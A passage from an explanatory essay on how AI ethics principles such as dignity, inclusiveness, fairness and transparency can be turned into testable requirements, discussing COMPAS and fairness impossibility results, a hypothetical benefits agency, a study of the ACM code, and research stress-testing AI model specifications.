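The meanings of dignity conflict most clearly if she wrote, while still well, that she would like a robot companion even if she came to mistake it for a living animal. Respect for her choice is then a reason to give her the cat. Someone who sees dignity as a limit on choice could still object that nobody should spend her last years deceived by a machine. That objection has some force, but it would also apply to a family that lets her believe her late husband is at work, which many people would consider kind. Nearly everyone could agree that the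 staff should keep visiting her. The South Korean annex warns against exploiting people's vulnerability and against designs that encourage them to depend too much on AI. Both warnings are reasons to add the cat without cutting the visits.

The sexual picture violates human dignity in all four senses. The man uses his colleague merely as a means to amuse his friends, treats her as someone of low rank, and ignores her choice. Any plausible limit on degrading treatment would also forbid what he did. Under the South Korean annex, suppliers should design AI so that nobody can misuse it to harm human dignity. The annex gives sexual composites made without consent as its example, and says users should not make them.

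This case is also a problem for Macklin. Suppose the colleague never finds out. The picture is invented, so it reveals no true fact about her body, and it doesn't stop her from doing anything she wants to do. Privacy and autonomy can perhaps cover the wrong if they are interpreted broadly enough to include a right to control one's likeness. Equal worth explains it more directly, because the man treated her as material. "Respect for persons" would explain it about as well, so the case is better evidence against reducing dignity to autonomy than for keeping the word "dignity".

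The different meanings of dignity lead to different answers if an actress licenses her likeness for such pictures. Respect for choice permits this, but a court that followed the German reasoning about peep shows might not. Canada's Supreme Court has held that the appearance of consent does not necessarily settle whether material is degrading, and can even make the material more degrading. A developer who promised only to "respect human dignity" would not know from this whether to accept her licence.

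Kant's ban doesn't help much with the automated refusal, since the benefits office isn't using the applicant for anything. The idea of dignity as high rank fits the complaint better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related idea that the philosopher Stephen Darwall finds in the seventeenth-century jurist Samuel Pufendorf. On this account, dignity is the standing to make claims on other people, and whenever we address someone we treat them as a responsible being who can answer. Pufendorf's example is a person who replies to an insult with "I am not a Dog but a Man as well as yourself". The benefits office has given the applicant nobody to whom he could say this.

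Someone who cares mainly about choice may be satisfied with much less. If the email explains the decision and links to a working appeal form, the applicant can pursue his claim without speaking to an official. He may prefer this, since describing a disability to a stranger can be humiliating. The South Korean annex is closest to this position. It says suppliers should explain the criteria and main grounds of important decisions and provide a way to request an explanation or object, but it calls for human intervention only where necessary. UNESCO's text comes closer to treating the applicant as someone of rank, because it calls for a member of staff who can review and correct the decision. An office can satisfy both positions by offering a form and a telephone number and letting applicants choose.

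### Uses that can guide conduct

"Dignity" gives the clearest guidance when a text attaches it to a named practice. According to McCrudden, the philosopher Jacques Maritain suggested in the 1940s that the drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights agree on which practices to prohibit, such as torture, and leave aside why they were wrong. Sexual pictures of real people made without their consent are a good candidate for such a prohibition. A developer can test whether an image generator makes them, and block them, without first choosing between Kant's and Waldron's accounts of dignity.

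Dignity as high rank is useful for systems that make decisions about people because it raises the practical question of whether a person can reach somebody who will listen and has the power to change the result. The benefits office can answer yes or no, and an inspector can check by calling the number. Kant's ban is harder to inspect because it often depends on motives. The care home may say it bought the cat for the woman's happiness, and only its budget papers might show otherwise. The ban is still useful to managers willing to ask themselves whether they would buy the cat if it saved no staff time.

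Macklin's advice to drop "dignity" is sound where a drafter means respect for choice, because "consent" or "autonomy" is clearer. The word is least helpful as an unexplained limit on choice. When French judges considered the same kind of show, the court in Marseille held that it did not affront dignity, but the Council of State held that it did. Because developers have no such court to ask, issuers who want to forbid something that people may freely agree to should name it, say whether consent ever makes a difference, and give someone the authority to decide doubtful cases.

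## Inclusiveness and fairness: when making a value exact splits it

"Inclusive" has at least five senses in AI principles. It can mean that a system doesn't discriminate unjustly, that everyone can use it, that the people it affects have a say in it, that it was trained on data about them, or that they share in its economic gains. The South Korean government's 2026 principles contain all five. A job-search app could fail in any one of these senses and still do well in the others.

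| Sense | Place in the Korean text | How the app could fail |
|---|---|---|
| No unjust discrimination | Principle of fairness and inclusiveness | It shows women fewer well-paid jobs than equally qualified men |
| Access for all | Same principle | Blind people's screen-reading software doesn't work with it |
| A say in decisions | Same principle | Its makers never ask job seekers what they think |
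| Presence in the data | Annex to the same principle | It misjudges CVs from rural schools because it learned from very few |
| Shared gains | Introduction, and annex on accountability | Nearly all the jobs and profits it creates are in the capital |

The Korean annex says fair access means that nobody faces unjust barriers because of their device, income, digital skills or the way a product works. It does not require the same results for everyone. Suppose people over 60 can use the app as easily as anyone else but get half as many interviews. They have access, so they would have to complain of discrimination instead, and the principle only covers discrimination that is "unjust". The annex adds that bias is hard to remove completely and that context determines which biases lead to discrimination. Both points are true, but they leave the app's makers to decide whether their own app discriminates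 unjustly.

Other issuers group the senses differently. The OECD's first heading begins with "inclusive growth", which is the economic sense. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2025) compared the EU expert group's seven headings with the results of ten earlier reviews. It matched the heading on diversity, non-discrimination and fairness to "Fairness/Justice", and diversity dropped out of the comparison. Faveri and Bhasin separated two of the senses in their study of national strategies. They coded participation as an approach, meaning a way to reach a goal, and diversity and inclusion as a principle. A government that promised public hearings without mentioning inclusion would therefore count under the approach but not the principle.

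### When one kind of inclusion costs another

According to the Korean annex, AI can make more errors about groups whose experiences are missing from its data. One remedy is to collect more data from those groups, but this can mean watching a minority more closely than everyone else.

Suppose a health service wants its automated telephone line to understand two dialects, one with 490,000 speakers and one with 10,000. The line misunderstands about 10% of callers. To measure that rate to within two percentage points for each dialect, the service needs to record roughly 800 to 900 callers per dialect, because precision depends mainly on the number of recordings and much less on the number of speakers. That is about 8% of the minority dialect's speakers but less than 0.2% of the majority's.

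The Korean principle on privacy requires suppliers to collect only the minimum personal data needed for their purpose. Whether collecting the recordings complies depends on how the service states its purpose. If the purpose is a line that works for most callers, the service hardly needs the minority's recordings, but if the line must work equally well for both groups, 800 recordings may be the minimum. The service could ask for volunteers, pay them and delete the recordings after testing, though the volunteers may not speak like the people who refused.

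Giving people a say can also take up their time without benefiting them. Suppose the health service signs the contract for its telephone line and then invites deaf patients to a meeting. They explain that they can't use a telephone line. The service thanks them, publishes their comments and launches the line unchanged. It could claim that the patients had participated in the annex's sense, because they had stated their views and the service had considered those views. The annex sets a slightly higher standard for suppliers, who should try to reflect affected people's views in their products, but an outsider can't easily check whether a supplier has tried.

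It is easier to check whether the meeting took place before the contract, whether anything changed afterwards, and what reasons the service gave for rejecting a suggestion. If the system didn't change, the suggestions may have been bad or unaffordable, so this doesn't prove the consultation was a sham, though ten consultations without any change would be much more suspicious.

### Why equal treatment has several measures

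Non-discrimination looks like the easiest of the five senses to make exact, because an auditor can count a system's mistakes in each group. The difficulty is that there are several ways to count them. Suppose a court uses software to label defendants as having a high or low risk of reoffending. Four quantities matter for each group:

- The *base rate* (p) is the share of the group who reoffend.
- The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of people labelled high risk among those who don't reoffend.
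- The *false negative rate* (FNR) is the share of people labelled low risk among those who do reoffend.
- The *positive predictive value* or *precision* (PPV) is the share of people who reoffend among those labelled high risk.

It would seem fair for the FPR, FNR and PPV each to be the same in both groups. However, the four quantities are linked. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the software correctly labels pN × (1 − FNR) of them high risk. For each correct high-risk label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. Dividing this by the number of people who don't reoffend, (1 − p)N, gives

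FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If the PPV and FNR are the same in two groups but the base rates differ, the FPRs generally have to differ too. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this formula to show that no such software can equalise all three. Here is an example with 1,000 defendants in each group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
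| Reoffend, labelled high risk | 400 | 160 |
| Reoffend, labelled low risk | 100 | 40 |
| Don't reoffend, labelled high risk | 100 | 40 |
| Don't reoffend, labelled low risk | 400 | 760 |
| PPV | 80% | 80% |
| FNR | 20% | 20% |
| FPR | 20% | 5% |

A high-risk label is equally reliable in both groups, and the software misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But among people who won't reoffend, those in group A are four times as likely to get a high-risk label as those in group B.

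The developer can equalise the FPRs only by letting the FNRs or the PPVs differ. If group A's FPR fell to 5% and its PPV stayed the same, the software would miss 400 of the group's 500 reoffenders instead of 100. Alternatively, if group B's FPR rose to 20% and its FNR stayed the same, the software would wrongly label 160 of its members high-risk instead of 40, and only half of the group's high-risk labels would be correct.

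Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for software that gives a probability instead of a label. They set three conditions. In each group, 70% of the people who score 70% should reoffend, and likewise for every other score. The average score of those who reoffend should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of those who don't. The result doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to human judges as well.

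The conflict disappears in two cases. The first is when both groups have the same base rate, which makes it possible to meet the three conditions but doesn't guarantee it. Software that gave every defendant the same score, equal to the shared base rate, would meet all three without helping the judge distinguish between defendants. The second case is perfect prediction. If the software only labels people high or low risk, it is enough that it never wrongly labels anyone high risk, because the PPV is then 100% and the FPR is zero in both groups.

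Other measures conflict too. *Statistical parity* requires the software to label the same share of each group high risk. According to *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026), software can meet this requirement and also have equal FPRs and FNRs only if the groups' base rates are equal or the software assigns labels at random. A longer checklist of measures doesn't help either, since *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite list of criteria can certify that a system is fair.

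### COMPAS

This mathematics became prominent because of a dispute over COMPAS, a program that many American courts use to help decide bail, sentences and parole. Its maker, Northpointe, used 137 questions about each defendant, including some on education and employment, but declined to share its calculations, according to Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system*. Race was not one of the inputs.

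In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared defendants' COMPAS scores with their later records. It found that Black defendants who didn't reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. It also described two people arrested for petty theft. A Black woman who had taken a child's bike and scooter, and had only juvenile misdemeanours on her record, scored 8 out of 10 and did not reoffend. A white man with two armed robberies on his record scored 3 and went on to commit grand theft.

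Northpointe replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for Black and white defendants, meaning that the PPVs were equal. Chouldechova examined the records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that both sides had their facts right. The base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. By the formula, if the PPVs and FNRs had been equal, the FPR would have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual gap was wider, partly because COMPAS missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders.

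Criminal history explains only part of the gap. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high.

The base rates may be wrong, because the data includes only the reoffending that the authorities detect. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If 60% of each group actually reoffended, but the police caught 85% of the Black reoffenders and 65% of the white ones, the recorded rates would be 51% and 39%, as they were in Broward County. There is no evidence that these were the true figures, but neither side's statistics could rule them out, because COMPAS's apparent accuracy in each group depends on the same records.

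### Who bears the mistake

One reply to the impossibility result is that nobody needs every measure at once, because the purpose of a system determines which mistakes matter most. If a high-risk label leads to a longer sentence, the people with the strongest complaint are those who would not have reoffended. Chouldechova shows that the difference between their average sentences in the two groups is

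(longer sentence − shorter sentence) × (FPR in group A − FPR in group B)

If a high-risk label means ten months in jail and a low-risk label means none, the people in the example who wouldn't have reoffended serve two months on average in group A and half a month in group B. A court that uses the labels this way has good reason to compare the two groups' false positive rates.

If the label brings help, the most serious mistake is to miss someone who needs it. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a school that predicts which pupils will fail ninth grade and offers them tutoring. A pupil who is tutored unnecessarily loses some free time, but one whom the software misses may fail the year. The school should therefore compare false negative rates (FNRs).

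American regulators assess hiring by comparing the share of applicants an employer selects from each group. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes their four-fifths rule, under which a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's counts as evidence of discrimination. If an employer selects 50% of male applicants, selecting fewer than 40% of female applicants would count against it. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates suitable for employment but hard to justify for predicting crime.

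Purpose narrows the choice but doesn't always settle it. A judge who sets bail needs a label that means the same thing for everyone, while a defendant who won't reoffend wants protection from a wrong label. The philosophers whose views the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes would judge the court example differently:

- Brian Hedden argues that the only statistical measure necessary for fairness is that each score means the same in every group. The high-risk label passes, but the low-risk label fails, because 20% of the people who get it in group A reoffend, compared with 5% in group B.
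- Babic and Johnson King look at the ratio of false positives to false negatives, as a sign of whether the decision-maker cares equally about each group. Counted in people, the ratio is one to one in both groups, so the software passes.
- Lazar and Stone consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and developers could improve it without unreasonably worsening it for others. The software is right about 80% of group A and 92% of group B, so if group A is disadvantaged, the verdict depends on whether a better model is available.

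These three tests give different results because they rest on different views of what people owe each other, so people still disagree about what is fair even when they all accept the same numbers.

A more radical reply is that we shouldn't start by comparing groups. *algorithmic fairness category error* distinguishes complaints about how defendants fare relative to each other from complaints that the state fails to give defendants what it owes each of them, and argues that researchers have concentrated too much on the first kind. The court example supports this, because raising group B's false positive rate to 20% would equalise the error rates by wrongly labelling another 120 people, without helping anyone in group A.

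Ben Green and Lily Hu object that calling a conflict between statistics an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2021) proposes moving from formal to substantive fairness, which also considers the social inequalities behind the base rates and the harm a high score does. For example, a court could use the score to offer people transport to their hearings instead of jailing them. Wrong labels would then do much less damage, but officials would still need error rates for each group to find out who was missing the help.

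### How far the conflict reaches in practice

Few people demand exact equality, but relaxing it doesn't remove the conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a risk score can nearly meet their three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. To find out how close the base rates have to be in practice, Bell and colleagues looked for selections of people that nearly equalised FPR, FNR and PPV across groups. With a tolerance of five percentage points, they found solutions where base rates differed by up to 10 points, and sometimes 20. In tests on five real datasets, only three of 32 combinations of outcome and group had no solution. One of the three involved a German exam in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban ones.

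This is encouraging, but Bell and colleagues used everyone's actual outcomes to show that fair selections exist. A developer has to find one without knowing the outcomes, and the paper leaves open how to do that.

A tolerance in percentage points can also hide a large ratio. Suppose the court's software labelled far fewer people high risk and missed 92% of reoffenders in both groups, with the PPV still at 80%. The FPRs would be 2% in group A and 0.5% in group B. The groups would be within five points of each other on all three measures, yet people in group A who won't reoffend would still be four times as likely to be wrongly labelled high risk. Fewer people would be wrongly labelled overall, which is an improvement, but a regulator who cared about the ratio would see no progress.

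Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, calculate how much unfairness remains when software meets none of the conditions perfectly. They assume that its scores are right on average for the whole population. *Miscalibration* is the extent to which the same score means different things in different groups, and *imbalance* is the extent to which people with the same outcome get different scores. Each is a weighted sum, and together they equal what Elzayn and Goldin call the total unfairness budget:

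miscalibration + imbalance = mean squared error × difference in group share

The difference in group share is the gap between group A's share of the people who reoffend (71% in the court example) and its share of those who don't (38%), or about 0.33. If each label is treated as a score equal to its overall reoffending rate, the mean squared error is about 0.118, so the budget is about 0.039. Of this, 0.023 comes from the low-risk label, which corresponds to different reoffending rates in the two groups, and 0.016 comes from the difference in false positive rates. An adjustment that leaves the error unchanged can only move unfairness between these two sources, while more accurate predictions reduce the total.

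In Elzayn and Goldin's tests on the COMPAS data, methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase another, and increased the total because they made the predictions less accurate. The total can mislead, because unfairness against one group can cancel out unfairness against the other. The conflict also depends on predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Elzayn and Goldin construct an example with a numerical outcome in which imperfect predictions meet both conditions even though the groups differ.

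Another way out is to change the base rates. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) studies people who change their behaviour in response to the rule that classifies them. A suitable reward for complying can then equalise the groups' base rates. If complying is generally harder for one group, however, equal PPVs require a larger reward for that group, so the groups face different stakes even though their error rates are equal. For example, defendants who live far from the court might need a bigger incentive to attend.

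Equalising base rates only in the data is less reliable. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites a 2026 study by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data until the base rates matched. There appeared to be parity on traditional measures, but a disparity of about 10% remained when they checked against data from audit studies, which test how employers treat comparable applicants.

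Somebody still has to choose the measure and the tolerance. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) notes that this choice is often left to the algorithm's designer. Bell and colleagues recommend consulting the people affected and experts in the field, and setting the tolerance in advance. The people consulted would then have a specific decision to influence. Before buying the software, the court could show defence lawyers, victims' groups and former defendants what each option would do to the two groups, and ask which mistakes they would accept.

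## From a value to a requirement that can be tested

An agency that has promised only to "be transparent" still has to work out what choices that involves. Turning a value into requirements and tests for a particular system is called *operationalisation*. It involves six decisions: which sense of the word to use, who owes the duty, what happens when the value conflicts with another, how much is enough, how to check, and who settles disputes. Each decision makes the value easier to test but leaves out part of what people meant by it.

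In this invented example, a benefits agency receives 100,000 claims for housing support a year. Its software pays 80,000 immediately and holds the other 20,000 for an officer to check, which takes about a month.

### Choosing a sense and a duty-holder

"Transparent" could mean that the agency tells people it uses software, that it explains individual results, or that it publishes the code and overall results for outsiders to study. If the agency decides to explain individual results to the people whose claims it holds, a woman waiting for her rent money gets an explanation she can use. But a newspaper that suspects the software of holding single parents' claims twice as often as other people's can't find out from individual letters. The 80,000 people whose claims the software paid don't get an explanation either, even if some of them received too little. The agency could also publish its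 overall results, but that would be a separate requirement with its own test.

The agency then has to decide who owes the explanation. The supplier knows how the software works, and the agency knows the claimant. If the rule says only that claimants should get an explanation, each can wait for the other to give it. The South Korean government's annex warns that public bodies shouldn't use procurement or outsourcing to pass their responsibility to others. On that view, the agency should owe the explanation, and its contract should require the supplier to log the reason for every hold. The requirement still doesn't cover anyone else who contributed to the problem. If a mistake in the tax office's records caused the hold, the agency can tell the claimant so in its letter, but the tax office owes her nothing under the requirement.

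### When disclosure clashes with privacy

Suppose 3,000 of the 20,000 held claims involve data about another person. The software holds one woman's claim because tax records list a man with a good salary at her address, which suggests she has a partner whose income she didn't declare. He is actually a former tenant. A full explanation would give her his name and salary. Leaving them out protects him, but she may then not know what she has to disprove.

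Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues argue in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (2019) that the field should concentrate on conflicts between principles. People can easily agree on a list of principles when they don't have to choose between them. One of the paper's examples is a British parliamentary committee's view that AI with a substantial impact on someone's life is unacceptable unless it can give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Applied strictly, this could rule out software that diagnoses an illness more accurately than doctors but can't fully explain its diagnoses.

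Whittlestone and colleagues distinguish strict trade-offs, where more of one value always means less of another, from practical ones that better technology or organisation might remove. Much of the agency's problem is practical. If it asked claimants who else had recently lived at their address before it matched the records, it might clear up 1,800 of the 3,000 cases without disclosing anything. Research into such solutions takes time, however, and Whittlestone and colleagues point out that delaying a technology also delays its benefits. For strict trade-offs they recommend extensive public engagement, because a cost-benefit calculation can hide judgements about values.

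Their case rests on examples and a comparison with medical ethics. They don't test whether organisations that start from clashes make better decisions. Clashes may also be only part of the difficulty, since the agency had to decide what the value meant and who was responsible for it before it could see this clash. But they are right that an officer can't work out from either "transparency" or "privacy" what to write in the remaining 1,200 letters.

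The agency could rank the two values. Several philosophers have proposed *lexical* rankings, which require fully satisfying the higher principle before considering the lower one, as Furlan (2024) describes in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*. If privacy came first, the woman's letter could not mention the other person at all, while if transparency came first, the agency would have to send her his salary.

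The South Korean government had good reason not to adopt a fixed ranking, because either order gives bad results. Its 2026 principles acknowledge that values and principles may conflict in practice. They recommend that the parties involved use the principles as a starting point for discussion and find a balance that suits the situation.

This clause is weak because the parties are seldom equal or even all present. The agency and its supplier will design the letters without the woman, and the former tenant doesn't know there is anything to discuss. The clause also doesn't specify who should start the discussion, how long it may take or what happens if the parties can't agree. On explanations, the annex adds that suppliers should consider personal information, security and trade secrets, but it doesn't settle how to weigh these against the need to explain. The government also plans a self-assessment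 checklist and expects ministries to write more detailed guidelines for their own fields. These could provide default answers, but without them the agency will probably decide alone.

### Balancing and specification

*Balancing* means weighing competing principles in a particular case. *Compassionate Principlism* gives an example from Beauchamp and Childress, whose textbook made a set of four principles standard in medical ethics. A doctor has promised to take her son to the library, but a patient needs her to stay late. The doctor considers how urgent the trip is, whether they could go another day and whether a colleague could take over. An officer at the benefits agency could similarly ask how badly the claimant needs the man's name and whether the claimant or the man has reason to fear the other.

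Balancing can take account of facts that nobody foresaw, but its critics object that it gives no reason for the weights. Furlan quotes the philosopher Henry Richardson, who complains of its "arbitrariness and lack of rational grounding". If 30 officers share the 1,200 cases, two women in the same position could get different letters, and neither could show that her officer had made a mistake.

Richardson's alternative, set out in *Specifying norms as a way to resolve concrete ethical problems* (1990), is *specification*. Instead of weighing two broad principles, one narrows at least one of them by stating when, where and for whom it holds. The narrower version must still be a version of the original, and should fit better with the other principles that people accept. The agency might adopt this one:

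> The agency tells the claimant what kind of record led to the hold, what the record suggests and from what date, but not any other person's name or income.

The woman's letter would then say that tax records show another adult at her address since March. She can reply with a tenancy agreement showing that she moved in alone in May. This is still a form of transparency, because the agency has explained its decision. A rule requiring agencies to explain holds "where convenient" would also be narrower, but it would abandon the principle rather than specify it, because an agency could follow it without ever explaining anything.

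Some claimants won't be able to reply without a name, for example because two relatives and a lodger all receive post at their address. The agency could add an exception for them, and another for claimants with a violent former partner, but the list of exceptions may never be complete. Furlan defends the *uncodifiability thesis*, which holds that nobody can write a finite list of all the exceptions to a moral principle. If that is correct, specification can't completely replace balancing, but it can make balancing much rarer. If 60 of the 1,200 claimants need more than the standard letter, one experienced reviewer can decide all their cases and keep the decisions consistent.

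Beauchamp and Childress ended up with a similar division of labour. According to Furlan, they relied on balancing in the first few editions of their textbook and later added specification to prevent most conflicts. *Compassionate Principlism* quotes them as using specification to develop policies and balancing to judge particular cases.

*Principlism's Balancing Act* (2020) objects that both methods need a theory of what is good and bad for people, which the four principles don't provide. The agency's clause supports at least part of this objection. Keeping the man's salary secret makes sense only if revealing it would harm him more than keeping it secret harms her, so whoever drafted the clause had to weigh the two harms. Specification therefore still requires weighing. Its advantage is that the agency does most of it once, in a text that others can criticise, before it knows whose claim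 is at stake.

### A threshold, a test and someone to decide

The agency still has to decide how many explanations must arrive, and how soon. Suppose it promises to send the letter within five working days for 95% of held claims. It can then send 1,000 letters a year late, or not at all, and still keep its promise. If 1,500 claimants need a letter in another language and translation is slow, all the late letters could go to them, and two-thirds of the group would hear late. The agency could prevent this by applying the 95% target separately to each language group, which would take more checking.

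The South Korean government's principle of reliability includes setting a minimum level of performance for each use. The annex explains that an error tolerable in a convenience feature may not be tolerable where people's rights or safety are at stake. This gives a benefits agency a reason to set a high threshold, but not a specific number.

To test compliance, an inspector could draw 400 held claims at random and check that each letter went out on time and that its reason matches the one in the software's log. If the agency exactly meets its target, the inspector should expect 20 failures, though chance will often produce 15 or 25. A rule that fails the agency at 21 or more would therefore fail it more than 40% of the time. Raising the threshold to 28 reduces this to about 5%, but an agency that sends only 93% of its letters on time, leaving 1,400 late, would then pass nearly half the time.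 Whoever writes the test has to decide whether the agency or its claimants should bear the risk of an unlucky sample.

This test also checks the letters rather than whether claimants understand them. The inspector could phone some claimants and ask whether they know what to do next, but the agency could then write its letters just to score well on that question. A letter that says "Please send proof of income" would score well because it is easy to understand, but it wouldn't tell the woman why the software flagged her claim.

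Somebody therefore has to decide whether "please send proof of income" counts as an explanation. The agency can't credibly judge its own letters, so it could appoint an independent reviewer who sees the whole file, including the data withheld from the claimant, and publishes anonymized decisions. In practice, "explanation" would come to mean whatever the reviewer accepts. But the reviewer would hear only from people who complain, perhaps 400 of the 20,000, and people who couldn't understand the letter are unlikely to complain.

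The finished requirement might read:

> When the agency holds a claim, it tells the claimant within five working days, in a language the claimant reads, that software selected the claim, what kind of record led to the hold, and how to correct that record. The agency does not name other people or give their income unless the reviewer decides that the claimant needs this information to reply. The agency meets the deadline for at least 95% of held claims in each language group. An independent reviewer decides complaints.

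An inspector could find the agency in breach of this, but it covers much less than most people mean by transparency.

### What existing methods decide

Several organisations have published methods that help with some of these decisions. In 2020, the EU expert group turned its seven headings into a self-assessment checklist called ALTAI. IEEE 7000, a 2021 standard from the engineers' association, describes how to take ethical values into account during design. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023 by two international standards bodies, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI. Also in 2023, NIST, the American standards agency, published the AI Risk Management Framework, and UNESCO published an ethical impact assessment.

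| Method | What it fixes | What the benefits agency would still have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| ALTAI | Questions to ask, such as whether users receive an explanation of decisions | What counts as a "yes", and who checks the answers |
| IEEE 7000 | A process for identifying values, putting them in order of priority and tracing each to design requirements | Which values come first, and the thresholds |
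| ISO/IEC 42001 | Policies, assigned roles, impact assessments and internal audits, which outside auditors can certify | What a good explanation contains, and how many claimants must get one |
| NIST framework | Four groups of tasks: govern, map, measure and manage | How much risk to tolerate |
| UNESCO's assessment | Questions about who could be harmed and how, mainly for public bodies that buy or build AI | Which answers should stop the project |

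These methods mostly regulate how an organisation makes decisions, not what it decides. An agency could follow ISO/IEC 42001, set its threshold at 60% and still get a certificate. This is partly deliberate, because the same standard has to suit both a hospital and a games company. A good process also records who chose the 60% and why, which gives critics a specific decision to challenge. IEEE 7000 would help most with the clash between disclosure and privacy, because it makes designers rank values for a particular system. ALTAI is easier to use but depends more on honest answers. Crosswalks, which match the items of one framework to those of another, can save an agency from answering similar questions twice, but they don't supply the missing thresholds.

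A law can specify what a value requires, who must comply, by when, and the penalty for a breach. Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people must design them so that people learn they are dealing with AI by the time the interaction begins, unless this is obvious. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and a company that breaches it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

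Article 50, however, covers only notice, which is probably the part of transparency that is easiest to provide and least likely to clash with privacy. If the benefits agency used a chatbot to take claims, the woman would learn that she was talking to a machine. Article 50 would not entitle her to know that other software, which never interacts with her, had held her claim. The Act has stricter duties for software that public authorities use to assess benefit claims, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

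### Testing a code of ethics on developers

Principles that are not backed by inspections or fines have to work by persuasion. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether they do, using the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing. The ACM intends the code to "serve as a basis for ethical decision making".

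The participants were 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. Each imagined being the new lead developer at a fictional company. About half, chosen at random (29 students and 49 professionals), read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then chose between two actions, or answered "unsure", in 11 situations. Most of the situations came from real dilemmas that developers had described online.

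The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals. In one situation, developers could either take data home on a personal drive to finish their work or stay late at the office. Among professionals, 84% chose to stay late in both the group that saw the code and the group that didn't. The code still made no significant difference when the analysis included only students who had opened the full code or spent at least 30 seconds on the background page.

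This is good evidence against a large effect but not against a small one. With 49 professionals in one group and 56 in the other, the margin of error on a difference between them can be as large as 19 percentage points. In one situation about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals with the code and 50% of the others chose the same action, but even this gap wasn't significant after correction for the 11 tests. Both groups had also read that their company cared about ethics, so the experiment measured only what the code's text added to that message. Participants reported what they intended to do, and they might act differently at work. McNamara and colleagues also cite several earlier studies, mostly outside computing, in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code.

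A side result may be more useful. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software reduced a car's emissions only when it detected an inspection. The 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards were less willing than the others to write such software, and none of them said they would. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that the story changed their minds. Researchers could easily test that by telling the story to a random half of a class.

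### How AI models read one text

Companies now also write principles for AI models. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, for example, is a long document about how its models should behave. Developers use such texts in training, and they use other models to judge whether an answer complies. They can therefore test one text on thousands of cases, which would be very expensive with human judges.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for cases in which values clash. They took random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had AI models write requests that set the two against each other. One request was for a paragraph telling a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs. Twelve models from four companies answered the requests, and another model scored how strongly each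 answer favoured or opposed each value. The models' answers differed substantially on more than 70,000 of about 300,000 requests.

The twelve models had been trained on different companies' principles, so this figure doesn't show that any one text is unclear. A better test used five OpenAI models and OpenAI's spec. Judges found that all five answers broke the spec or were doubtful in 1.1% of randomly sampled scenarios, but in 5.1% of those where the models disagreed strongly. If the spec were clear and consistent, one would expect a lower rate where the models disagreed, since five very different answers should usually include one that complies. Zhang and colleagues found that some of the principles contradicted each other. For example, if a user asks for risky information that might have a legitimate use, helping breaks a safety principle, while refusing breaks the principle of assuming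 good intentions.

The judges also disagreed with each other. Three models from different companies read the whole spec and assessed 5,000 answers. They objected to 40% of the answers on average, so they would have agreed 52% of the time by chance. They agreed 72% of the time, a chance-corrected score (kappa) of 0.42. In one case, a user asked for a bank's loan-assessment formula, and the model said it didn't have access to the formula and offered a simplified example. One judge accepted this, but another objected that the model hadn't advised the user to consult a professional. Both readings are defensible, so the drafters would need to say when a disclaimer is necessary. The scenarios were designed to be difficult, so judges would probably agree more often about ordinary requests.

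Studies from 2026 find similar problems with newer models. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two answers better satisfied a given principle. Different models agreed 73% of the time, but a single model agreed with itself only 81% of the time, so most of the disagreement came from inconsistency rather than different interpretations. They also compared two ways of applying a whole list of principles, which were giving the list to an AI judge and counting which answer more of the principles favoured. The two methods agreed 73% of the time, and 78% after the team improved the principles. When a list has no rule for combining its principles, part of the decision is therefore left to whoever applies it.

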